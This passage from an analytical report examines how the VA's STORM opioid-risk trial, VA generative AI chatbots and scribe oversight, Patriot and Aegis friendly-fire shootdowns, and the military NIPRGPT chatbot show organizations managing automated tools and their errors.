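|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.13 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Any recorded adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% | 1.18 (0.81 to 1.73) |
| Suicide-related event | 0.70% | 0.97% | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.05) |
| Accidental fall | 6.9% | 7.3% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.30) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

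Patients under the wider order also received more of the ten precautions the researchers counted, such as naloxone kits, drug screens and suicide safety plans, but the average gain was only half a precaution per patient.

Seven in ten patients under the wider order still went without a review. The top 5% of patients is five times as large as the top 1%, so a center that began with 18 patients to review might have had about 90 after the change. If it reviewed 30% of the 72 new patients, it would have done about 22 additional reviews, more than its original 18, and left 50 patients unreviewed. Strombotne and colleagues report that the expansion strained clinicians and caused logistical problems at many centers, which then looked for ways to streamline the process.

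The order had no detectable effect on recorded adverse events. The paper reports a rate of 12.2% in its text and 11.5% in a table, but the two groups are equal in both places. The records are also incomplete, because the VHA generally learns of an overdose or a fall only if the patient comes to one of its facilities. Patients who receive a review may visit more often, so doctors may record more of their overdoses and falls even if fewer take place, which could hide a real benefit.

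The VHA's records capture deaths wherever they occur, so mortality data don't have this problem. Strombotne and colleagues give this as their reason for adding mortality to the analysis after the trial had started. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events as the primary outcome and reviews and precautions as secondary ones. It doesn't list deaths. Mortality is therefore an exploratory outcome, which can suggest an effect but needs confirmation from a study designed to test it. Researchers register outcomes in advance because adding more later creates more chances to find a striking result by luck. Strombotne and colleagues state that mortality was the only outcome they added.

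### How far to trust the fall in deaths

Before adjustment, deaths were slightly more common under the wider order, at 6.9% against 6.7%. The reduction appears only after the researchers adjust for time, center and patient characteristics. Stepped-wedge analyses normally adjust for time, because patients under the wider order entered the study later, when death rates may have differed. The result therefore depends on whether the statistical model captured those changes correctly.

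The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the reviews alone. An odds ratio of 0.78 would reduce a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But the order led to reviews for only about 26% more patients. If the reviews accounted for the whole reduction, the death rate among those additional patients would have had to fall from 6.7% to roughly 1%, assuming they were otherwise typical. Few medical interventions reduce deaths that much in four months. At the weakest end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.94, their death rate would have had to fall only to about 5%, which is much more plausible.

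The order may also have helped patients who never received a review. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that the "very high" label could have changed how doctors prescribed opioids or how often patients came in for care. Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, studied 10,685 patients in the trial who had been taking opioids long term. Under the wider order, their risk of having opioids stopped was 11 percentage points lower and their risk of death was 3.3 points lower. Stopping opioids can be dangerous for such patients, so more caution about stopping might explain part of the benefit.

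By contrast, another secondary analysis linked the wider order to more deaths. Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* summarizes 2023 work by Auty, Barr and colleagues on 28,251 VHA patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). About 1.4% of them died within 90 days. The odds of death were 1.7 times as high at centers under the wider order, which at that base rate would mean about ten more deaths per 1,000 patients. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were 5.9 times as high. Rastegar, a physician, suggests that doctors may have cut off or reduced opioids too quickly, and that centers may have had too little treatment to offer newly diagnosed patients.

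This finding has its own weaknesses. The estimate of 1.7 is imprecise, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.87. Auty and colleagues grouped patients by the center that diagnosed them, whether or not STORM had flagged them, so the order may never have applied to some of the people who died. A review can also uncover an addiction that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so patients diagnosed under the wider order might differ from those diagnosed before it. The comparison would then no longer be fully random. The figure of 5.9 comes from a subgroup the researchers chose afterward.

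Both results can be right because they concern different patients. A review might protect someone on a stable long-term prescription but endanger someone whose doctor discovers an addiction and stops the drug. If so, patients' safety depends partly on what a center can do after a review, which the completion rate doesn't measure. A center could complete 97% of its reviews and still have nowhere to send a patient for addiction treatment.

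### What went with higher completion

The threat did not explain why some centers completed nearly all of their reviews and others fewer than half, so Rogal and colleagues looked for other differences. One was "academic detailing", in which clinical pharmacists visit clinicians for one-on-one training and help with prescribing problems. Centers with more visits about pain in the six months before the order had completion rates 1.4 times as high, for example 70% instead of 50%. The researchers also asked which of 68 possible ways of organizing the reviews each center had used. Completion rates were also 1.4 times as high at centers where staff monitored their progress and adjusted their practice. The ratio was about 1.3 at centers where groups met regularly to share lessons and at centers that adapted the process to local needs, and about 1.2 at centers that held an initial training session.

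Nobody assigned these practices at random, so they may be signs of a well-run center rather than causes of its success. A center with spare staff can more easily monitor its progress and is also likely to finish more reviews. The pharmacists' visits, for example, may have been more common where managers already cared about opioid safety. Visits specifically about STORM had no association with completion, which would be odd if the visits worked by teaching people to use the dashboard. Completion was also 1.35 times as high where the person in charge was 35 or younger, but that association alone would not justify replacing an older coordinator.

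The results could also be due to chance. Researchers who test 68 practices at the usual 5% level should expect three or four to look significant even if none has any effect, and Rogal and colleagues found four. They present the results as hypotheses for later studies, and the evidence supports little more than that.

Two practices that resemble the threatened consequences were not associated with completing more reviews. Centers with a written implementation plan completed 0.82 times as many of their reviews as other centers, and those that relied on central technical assistance completed 0.85 times as many. Both intervals include 1, and centers that were already behind may have been more likely to write plans and ask for help. The survey provides no evidence that action plans and outside coaching would have helped the centers below 97%.

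### Capacity was never randomized

The trial randomly varied an order and a threat, but not the centers' staff, data, time or authority. Centers had to do the additional reviews largely with their existing staff, so the trial can show how units respond to a demand but not how they would respond to more resources.

The best evidence on resources comes from *Tracking the randomized rollout of a Veterans Affairs opioid risk management tool* (McCarthy, Chinman and colleagues, 2022), which drew on interviews with 78 staff members at 39 centers. Lack of time was a problem almost everywhere. Staff also lacked information about the task and feedback on how they were doing. The centers with the best overall ratings had more engaged leaders, but ratings did not differ significantly between centers with and without the threat. The threat could give a team a reason to hurry, but it could not give staff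 more time.

McCarthy and colleagues found no association between their ratings and a center's size or rural location. Rogal and colleagues found no association between completion and the number of patient visits, rural location or the complexity of the services offered. In the national surveys of predictive models, by contrast, small and rural hospitals tested their models less often. However, only 12 of the 89 centers in Rogal and colleagues' study were rural, so it could have missed a real difference.

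The task itself may explain the contrast. The VHA's national office built the model, ran it every night and delivered a list of names, so a center needed no data analysts of its own. The median center had 18 patients to review, few enough for one team. Validating STORM locally would have required analysts and far more cases, and small centers might well have fallen behind on that.

To test capacity directly, the VHA could give half of its centers an extra pharmacist or protected hours for reviews and leave the rest unchanged. The need has probably grown since the trial ended, and staff now also have AI chat tools to monitor. The Hospitalist's *VHA Facilities Report Severe Staffing Shortages* (2025) describes an annual survey by the department's inspector general in which all 139 VHA facilities reported a severe shortage in at least one occupation. They reported 4,434 severe shortages in total,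 up 50% in a year. These figures count hard-to-fill occupations rather than vacancies, so they don't measure how many hours a center has to review the patients STORM flags.

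## Chat tools and an AI note-taker under different rules in the same health system

In the STORM trial, the VHA's national office ran the model and sent every medical center a list of patients to review. The VHA's parent, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), left much more to individual clinicians when it introduced generative AI. VA gave staff two general-purpose chatbots, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT, and allowed them to enter patients' health information. It was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record.

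VA classed its AI scribe as "high-impact", which triggered federal safeguards. It did not class the chatbots that way, although clinicians used them for similar work, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on June 11. The inspectors reviewed documents and interviewed national leaders between October 2025 and February 2026. They did not compare medical centers or identify any patient whom a chatbot had harmed, so their findings are evidence only of missing safeguards. The health system has 171 medical centers and more than 1,000 outpatient clinics, according to Military Times' *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (2026).

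### What "high-impact" means

The Office of Management and Budget defines the class in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), its memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects health and safety, civil rights, access to services or certain other interests. Agencies must presume that AI used this way to diagnose patients, treat them or assess their risk is high-impact. An official who disagrees in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

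For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use;
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone who did not develop the system and a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor the AI after launch for harm and changes in performance;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
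- offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public and take it into account.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. An agency that doesn't follow them must stop using the AI for that purpose unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

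Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact. VA listed nothing in the inventory's category for uses it had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, so it apparently never treated the chatbots' clinical use as an exception that needed a written justification.

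A VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that VA staff always make care decisions. This argument is reasonable up to a point, because AI can contribute to a medical decision without being a principal basis for it. But under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. Clinicians also review and approve every note the scribe drafts, according to *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025), and VA still classed the scribe as high-impact. It is hard to see why a similar draft from a chatbot should need less testing.

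The chatbots have many more uses than the scribe, most of them harmless. But M-25-21 classifies uses rather than products, so VA could classify drafting clinical notes with VA GPT as high-impact without applying the same rules to drafting emails.

### Where the chain of oversight broke

A doctor might paste the transcript of a visit into VA GPT with a prompt telling the chatbot what to write. The doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and copies it into the patient's record, where another doctor may rely on it months later. VA could check for errors before, during and after this process, but the inspectors found gaps at each stage.

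VA offered training and tip sheets but did not test or select the prompts that clinicians used, even though the wording of a prompt can affect what a chatbot makes up or leaves out. Two employees built an app for sharing prompts, and the inspectors judged 79 of the 135 prompts in it (59%) to be clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. VA GPT had more than 100,000 users by October 2025, but VA had no way to measure how much of their use was clinical.

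The inspectors cite a study by Asgari and colleagues to show what can go wrong in AI-written notes. The AI fabricated content in 1.5% of the sentences it wrote, and 44% of the fabrications were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. That is about seven major fabrications per 1,000 sentences written and six major omissions per 1,000 relevant sentences. Omissions are probably harder to catch than fabrications, because the doctor has to remember information that isn't in the draft. The study did not test VA's chatbots, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

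Once a note was in the record, VA had no way to tell whether AI had written it. If VA learned, for example, that a popular prompt tended to leave out drug allergies, it could not find the notes written with that prompt and correct them.

Incident reports could not fill this gap. VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system the VHA shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system's list of possible causes did not include AI. In 2025, the VHA's National Center for Patient Safety asked for AI to be added, but the two agencies reached no formal decision.

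The patient safety center also had little contact with the teams that introduced the chatbots. Its AI lead told the inspectors that one meeting with the VHA's digital health office and several attempts to get in touch had not led to a joint working group. The teams were small. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preliminary warning issued in January, describes an informal collaboration between VA's chief AI officer and the VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff.

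### No mention of AI in the incident reports

The inspectors searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This doesn't show that the chatbots are safe, because an AI error would appear in such a search only if someone noticed it, learned that AI had drafted the note, filed a report and mentioned AI in it. The center's AI lead said that a patient safety manager might instead categorize the report by what happened to the patient. An allergy that AI left out of a note could then appear as an ordinary medication error.

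Errors could easily go unrecorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbots cause 1,000 errors a year that reach patients. Staff notice 200, recognize AI's role in 20, report two of those 20, and mention AI in one of those reports. If such reports average one a year, a search of a full year's reports would find none more than a third of the time.

The search also covered every kind of AI, and the VHA was already using AI to help doctors find tumors during colonoscopies. It found no mention of any AI, which suggests that staff rarely record AI's role. This isn't evidence that the chatbots have harmed anyone, and the system as it stood could not have shown whether they had.

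### Risk management at "the lowest reasonable level"

One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Leaders also stressed the responsibility of individual users. This goes further than the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, which tells agencies to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks, because a doctor who uses a chatbot is not necessarily such an official. Under the memo, the chief AI officer keeps track of high-impact uses and decides on waivers.

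Delegation works well for some of the checking. In a small clinic or a large hospital, the doctor who saw the patient is the best person to spot a false statement in the draft and can delete it. Detecting a pattern of errors across many notes takes more time and expertise. The inspectors cite federal safety guides that call for testing with local data and for AI experts, such as data scientists, on oversight committees, but a small clinic may have no such experts.

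If a prompt causes a serious error in 5% of notes, a clinic that checks 20 notes has a 36% chance of finding no errors, while a hospital that checks 100 has less than a 1% chance. At 15 minutes per note, checking 100 takes 25 hours. A hospital with 50 clinicians could do this in half an hour each, but a clinic with three would need more than eight hours each, and would have to repeat the checks when the prompt or the model changed.

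A central team could run the test once for everyone, but the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has few people to do it. Its AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), reports "a small number of AI experts" in a workforce of more than 400,000 and describes AI literacy as "uneven". VA planned to recruit at least ten experts, or about one for every 17 medical centers, and to set up AI governance in each of the VHA's regional networks. No published figures show how oversight capacity varies among VA sites, so the small clinic's disadvantage remains an inference.

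VA has been more willing to centralize purchasing than risk management. Charles Worthington, then its AI chief, said at a hearing that VA did not want "every medical center buying its own version of the same product", according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. But the inspectors found that local staff could develop or acquire AI without formal approval from the national AI teams.

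### The case for fast access

VA's leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimates that VA GPT saves each user about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25. Every VHA facility reports a severe staff shortage, so even a fraction of that saving would be valuable, and delay would be bad for patients too. M-25-21 also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements".

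However, the estimate of time saved is based on user feedback and does not show how carefully those users checked the output. The strategy also presents other evidence too favorably. It attributes a 22% decrease in mortality to STORM but omits that this result was exploratory.

The leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors called this analogy flawed, because a search engine finds links to existing pages while a chatbot writes new text, such as an entry for a medical record. Neither chatbot could search the web at the time of the review, although the VHA has since said that Copilot Chat can. The inspectors also pointed out that the same memorandum that directs agencies to cut bureaucracy requires them to match their risk management to the expected risk.

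The inspectors' own use of Copilot Chat suggests a compromise. They reviewed interview transcripts and other material with standardized prompts they had evaluated, and they checked the output against the originals. They did not consider this a high-impact use. VA could likewise test a few dozen common clinical prompts and recommend those that work, without delaying other uses of the chatbots.

### Commitments for April 2027

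The inspectors recommended that the VHA define which clinical uses of chatbots it permits, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and include AI in its patient safety programs. John Bartrum, then the VHA's head, agreed in principle to the first recommendation and fully to the other two, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. The VHA promised guidance on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, as well as penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety center plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize AI-related incidents. It has already supplied safety information for upcoming AI tools.

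The promised testing would apply to each use of AI rather than to each unit, as would the conditions HHS plans. Regional AI leaders are due to help write the guidance and could add local conditions, but the commitments do not require any.

Bartrum left in July 2026, less than two months after signing the commitments. VA does not appear to have published a progress report by early December, so it is unclear whether the work is on schedule.

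### Evidence from individual medical centers

The scribe pilot began at 10 medical centers in October 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz. The Orlando VA Health Care System (2026) announced its own start in January. Charon (2026) reported in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care* that primary care in Providence was due to follow on March 24. In September, VA was planning a gradual expansion under an enterprise contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026).

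The only published figures on use at particular sites seem to come from a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), which features Abridge, one of the scribe's vendors. At the Memphis medical center, primary care trained every clinician within a month, and 55% were using the scribe. The network covering California, Nevada and Hawaii had some of the highest use in the country. These adoption figures don't measure how well each site oversees the scribe.

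Neither VA nor its inspectors appear to have published the scribe's error rates by medical center. VA did test two scribes centrally in February 2025, with 16 specialists and simulated patients, as described in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that evaluations of such tools elsewhere have mostly measured time saved and satisfaction, and it treats the risks to communication and clinical reasoning as hypotheses to test.

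An Abridge manager told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians can rate each note and that a national VA team audits a sample. The chatbots lacked this shared oversight, but how much it helps a small site depends on how VA draws the sample. The note-taker had recorded nearly 400,000 visits by late June 2026. If the team picked 1,000 of those notes at random, a clinic with 400 recorded visits could expect only one of its notes to be checked. To learn whether the note-taker does worse at some sites, VA would have to audit a minimum number of notes from each.

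## Automated air defense in the US Army and the US Navy

An air defense crew may have one minute to decide whether to fire, while a VA doctor can usually take a few minutes to check a chatbot's draft. The US Army uses Patriot, which launches missiles from the ground, and the US Navy uses Aegis, which works aboard warships. The two systems are similar but have different radars, missiles and software, so a difference in results could come from the equipment as well as from the service that uses it. Both apply rules that engineers wrote in advance, unlike the chatbots the military now uses.

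Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two services to argue that an organization can build automation bias into its own training and procedures. In their account, the Army favored the system's decisions and the Navy favored human ones. Both services have shot down aircraft they should not have, so the harm is clear, but its cause is disputed.

### What the two systems automate

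Patriot and Aegis scan the sky, follow each object as a "track" and guide missiles to tracks that the system or its crew classifies as hostile. The classification depends on the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The table is based on Kahn and colleagues' comparison.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
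|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies tracks | One automatic mode | Three sets of rules that the crew can switch on separately |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

The designs differ in how finely a crew can adjust them. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

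### Training, modes and authority to fire

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and early studies found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army changed course after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley writes that success in the war made the Army complacent, and that the Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

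Certification did little to show whether a crew would notice a mistake by the system. Hawley reports that training before 2003 was meant more to certify crews for duty than to build their skill, and that crews showed they were ready by carrying out set drills. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

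The evidence about the Navy is thinner. Kahn and colleagues point out that several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, but they don't describe how the Navy certified these sailors. They also cite a 1991 training manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment. The manual appeared three years after the Navy's worst Aegis accident, so it can't show how the crew involved had trained. It also tells sailors that if time is short and they have no correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This advice shows distrust of the equipment, but it would hardly make a crew slower to fire.

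Authority to fire depended on the situation as well as the system's mode. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery could fire in self-defense without approval from headquarters. On an Aegis ship, the commanding officer is responsible for the decision to fire.

### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

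The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply, because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. The pilot and navigator didn't know about the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew also couldn't see the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

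The Patriot crew could have waited before firing, and the British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. The software's criteria made the mistake more likely because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might fire.

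US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the crew did follow procedures, better compliance would not have prevented the Tornado from being shot down.

### The Navy F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target.

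On April 2, radar interference caused Patriot to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F-18 where the missile should have been, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot.

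The extra check had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The check could work only if the director knew which mode the batteries were in and remembered it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this a judgment made with hindsight. According to a 2004 news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries.

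The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Like a deployment gate, this order withheld a function, but it applied to every battery, however capable its crew. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so in practice the order took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

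Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, all successful or probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft Patriot shot down makes 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly targets, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. As with a sepsis alarm where sepsis is rare, a tiny error rate per flight made a large share of the engagements wrong.

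The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's identifications. However, Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that crews still changed jobs too soon to become expert. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had reported in fiscal 2010 that Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

### How far organization explains the difference

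The evidence supports what Kahn and colleagues say about the Army. The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all describe crews whose training encouraged them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target, so a ban on automatic fire would not have prevented every mistake.

Kahn and colleagues' contrast with the Navy is harder to test. Patriot crews in Iraq had to stop ballistic missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft, while Aegis crews worked at sea and faced other threats. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for Aegis per engagement or per friendly flight. Their evidence can suggest how the two services came to make different kinds of mistakes, but not which approach led to fewer.

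Comparing the Army with itself over time is more informative. The Army first forbade automatic mode against aircraft and later made it the default, and Hawley predicted trouble in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. But training was not the only thing that changed, because the Army was also upgrading the software and giving Patriot a new mission over the same period.

*What is Human in Judgment?* held the software constant by giving West Point cadets and civilians the same aircraft identification task. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of their answers and civilians in 18.2%, even after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors. Cadets also changed their answers more often when researchers told them that the AI had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they were told it was still being tested (4.6%). The difference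 for civilians was negligible.

These results suggest that a military education doesn't necessarily produce blind trust, but they don't isolate its effect. Cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52% for civilians, and the civilians took the survey three years before the cadets did. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The totals suggest that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer, so it may not measure distrust of AI.

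### The case against the software

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that explanations based on crews and training start too late in a system's history. The US military has typically bought software in a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators comment mainly during final testing. By then, changing the basic design costs too much, so crews work around faults they could have pointed out years earlier.

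Some of Patriot's faults were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that its IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Pilots complained that Patriot radars regularly locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. In another article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a reporter describes operators seeing missiles that weren't there and a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, bursting into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

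Some of Ding's best evidence supports both explanations. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. The developers had not corrected the flaw, and the Army had not covered it in operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information. But he underrates the value of waiting in the Tornado case, where a crew that had practiced with false alarms might have held its fire. Hawley, whom Ding interviewed, blames both the training and the way the military buys its systems.

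Ding's example of a better process comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when developers in close contact with users repaired a flight-planning tool within 12 hours. The tool scheduled aircraft and did not identify targets, so the repair is only modest evidence that closer contact would prevent shootdowns.

### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes after it appeared on radar to decide whether to fire. Aegis data showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

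Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against automation, the reverse of the Army's problem. They write that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian, and *What is Human in Judgment?* repeats the claim, citing them. Ding, drawing on the official investigation, says only that Aegis provided accurate altitude data. If Aegis had labeled the plane civilian, the crew overruled a correct identification, but if it showed only altitudes, they may have trusted the system and misread it.

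The display was easy to misread because it didn't show whether a plane was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed for an indicator in the 1970s. His managers replied that the screen had little room, that more information might overload crews and that the Navy had never asked for it.

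Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. An operator who asked about 4474 would then have received accurate data about the descending Navy plane instead of the airliner. Another theory is that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. Both explanations are uncertain reconstructions.

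The software explanation is stronger for Aegis than for Patriot, but it doesn't absolve the Navy. Federal auditors, who finished their interviews more than three months before the shootdown, found that crews in Aegis trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the test threats. The Navy had therefore learned little about how crews would cope with a surprise. Ding also cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer recalled that the *Vincennes*'s tactical officer, who was uncomfortable with computers, used the screen for sticky notes.

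### An Aegis shootdown in 2024

A 2024 accident further weakens the contrast between the services. On December 22, in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. As with the Tornado, the crew mistook a friendly jet for a missile while IFF was failing. The sailors on watch did not know about the failure, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

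U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists organizational causes: too little training with the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and begun 15 training initiatives.

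Of these accidents, this one most closely resembles several units sharing one system. A fleet-wide software fault helps explain how an Aegis ship could mistake a jet for a missile, but not why *Gettysburg* did so that night. The ship's time away from its group might explain that, but one shootdown is too little evidence to rule out chance.

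## One chatbot for the whole US military

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. Staff from every service could use it, and about 700,000 people across the Department of Defense had tried it by the time it closed in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked it on its networks in April 2025, while the Air Force kept it authorized. Unlike Patriot and Aegis, which are different systems, NIPRGPT was the same software in both services.

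### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, explained the decision in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*. He said NIPRGPT had been "great for training" but "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and sensitive contract data. The Army also wanted AI tools to keep the records it needs to answer freedom of information requests. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, gave a related reason in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army was moving from experiments to everyday use and wanted a "governance framework" for it.

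The Department of the Air Force defended NIPRGPT in its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). The system had a formal authority to operate and had gone through independent security assessments. A certified "red team", whose members imitate attackers, had tested both the system and its language models. The Air Force logged and audited all use, and it barred users from entering personal, health, export-controlled or classified information.

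These safeguards address only part of the Army's concern, because a ban on personal information doesn't stop someone from pasting a list of soldiers' names and birth dates into the chat. The FAQ also dates from July 2025, three months after the block, so the Army may have rejected a less secure version than the one the Air Force later defended. In October 2024 the Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* described NIPRGPT accounts as Impact Level 4, a Pentagon security rating. By July 2025 the Air Force was listing the stricter Level 5.

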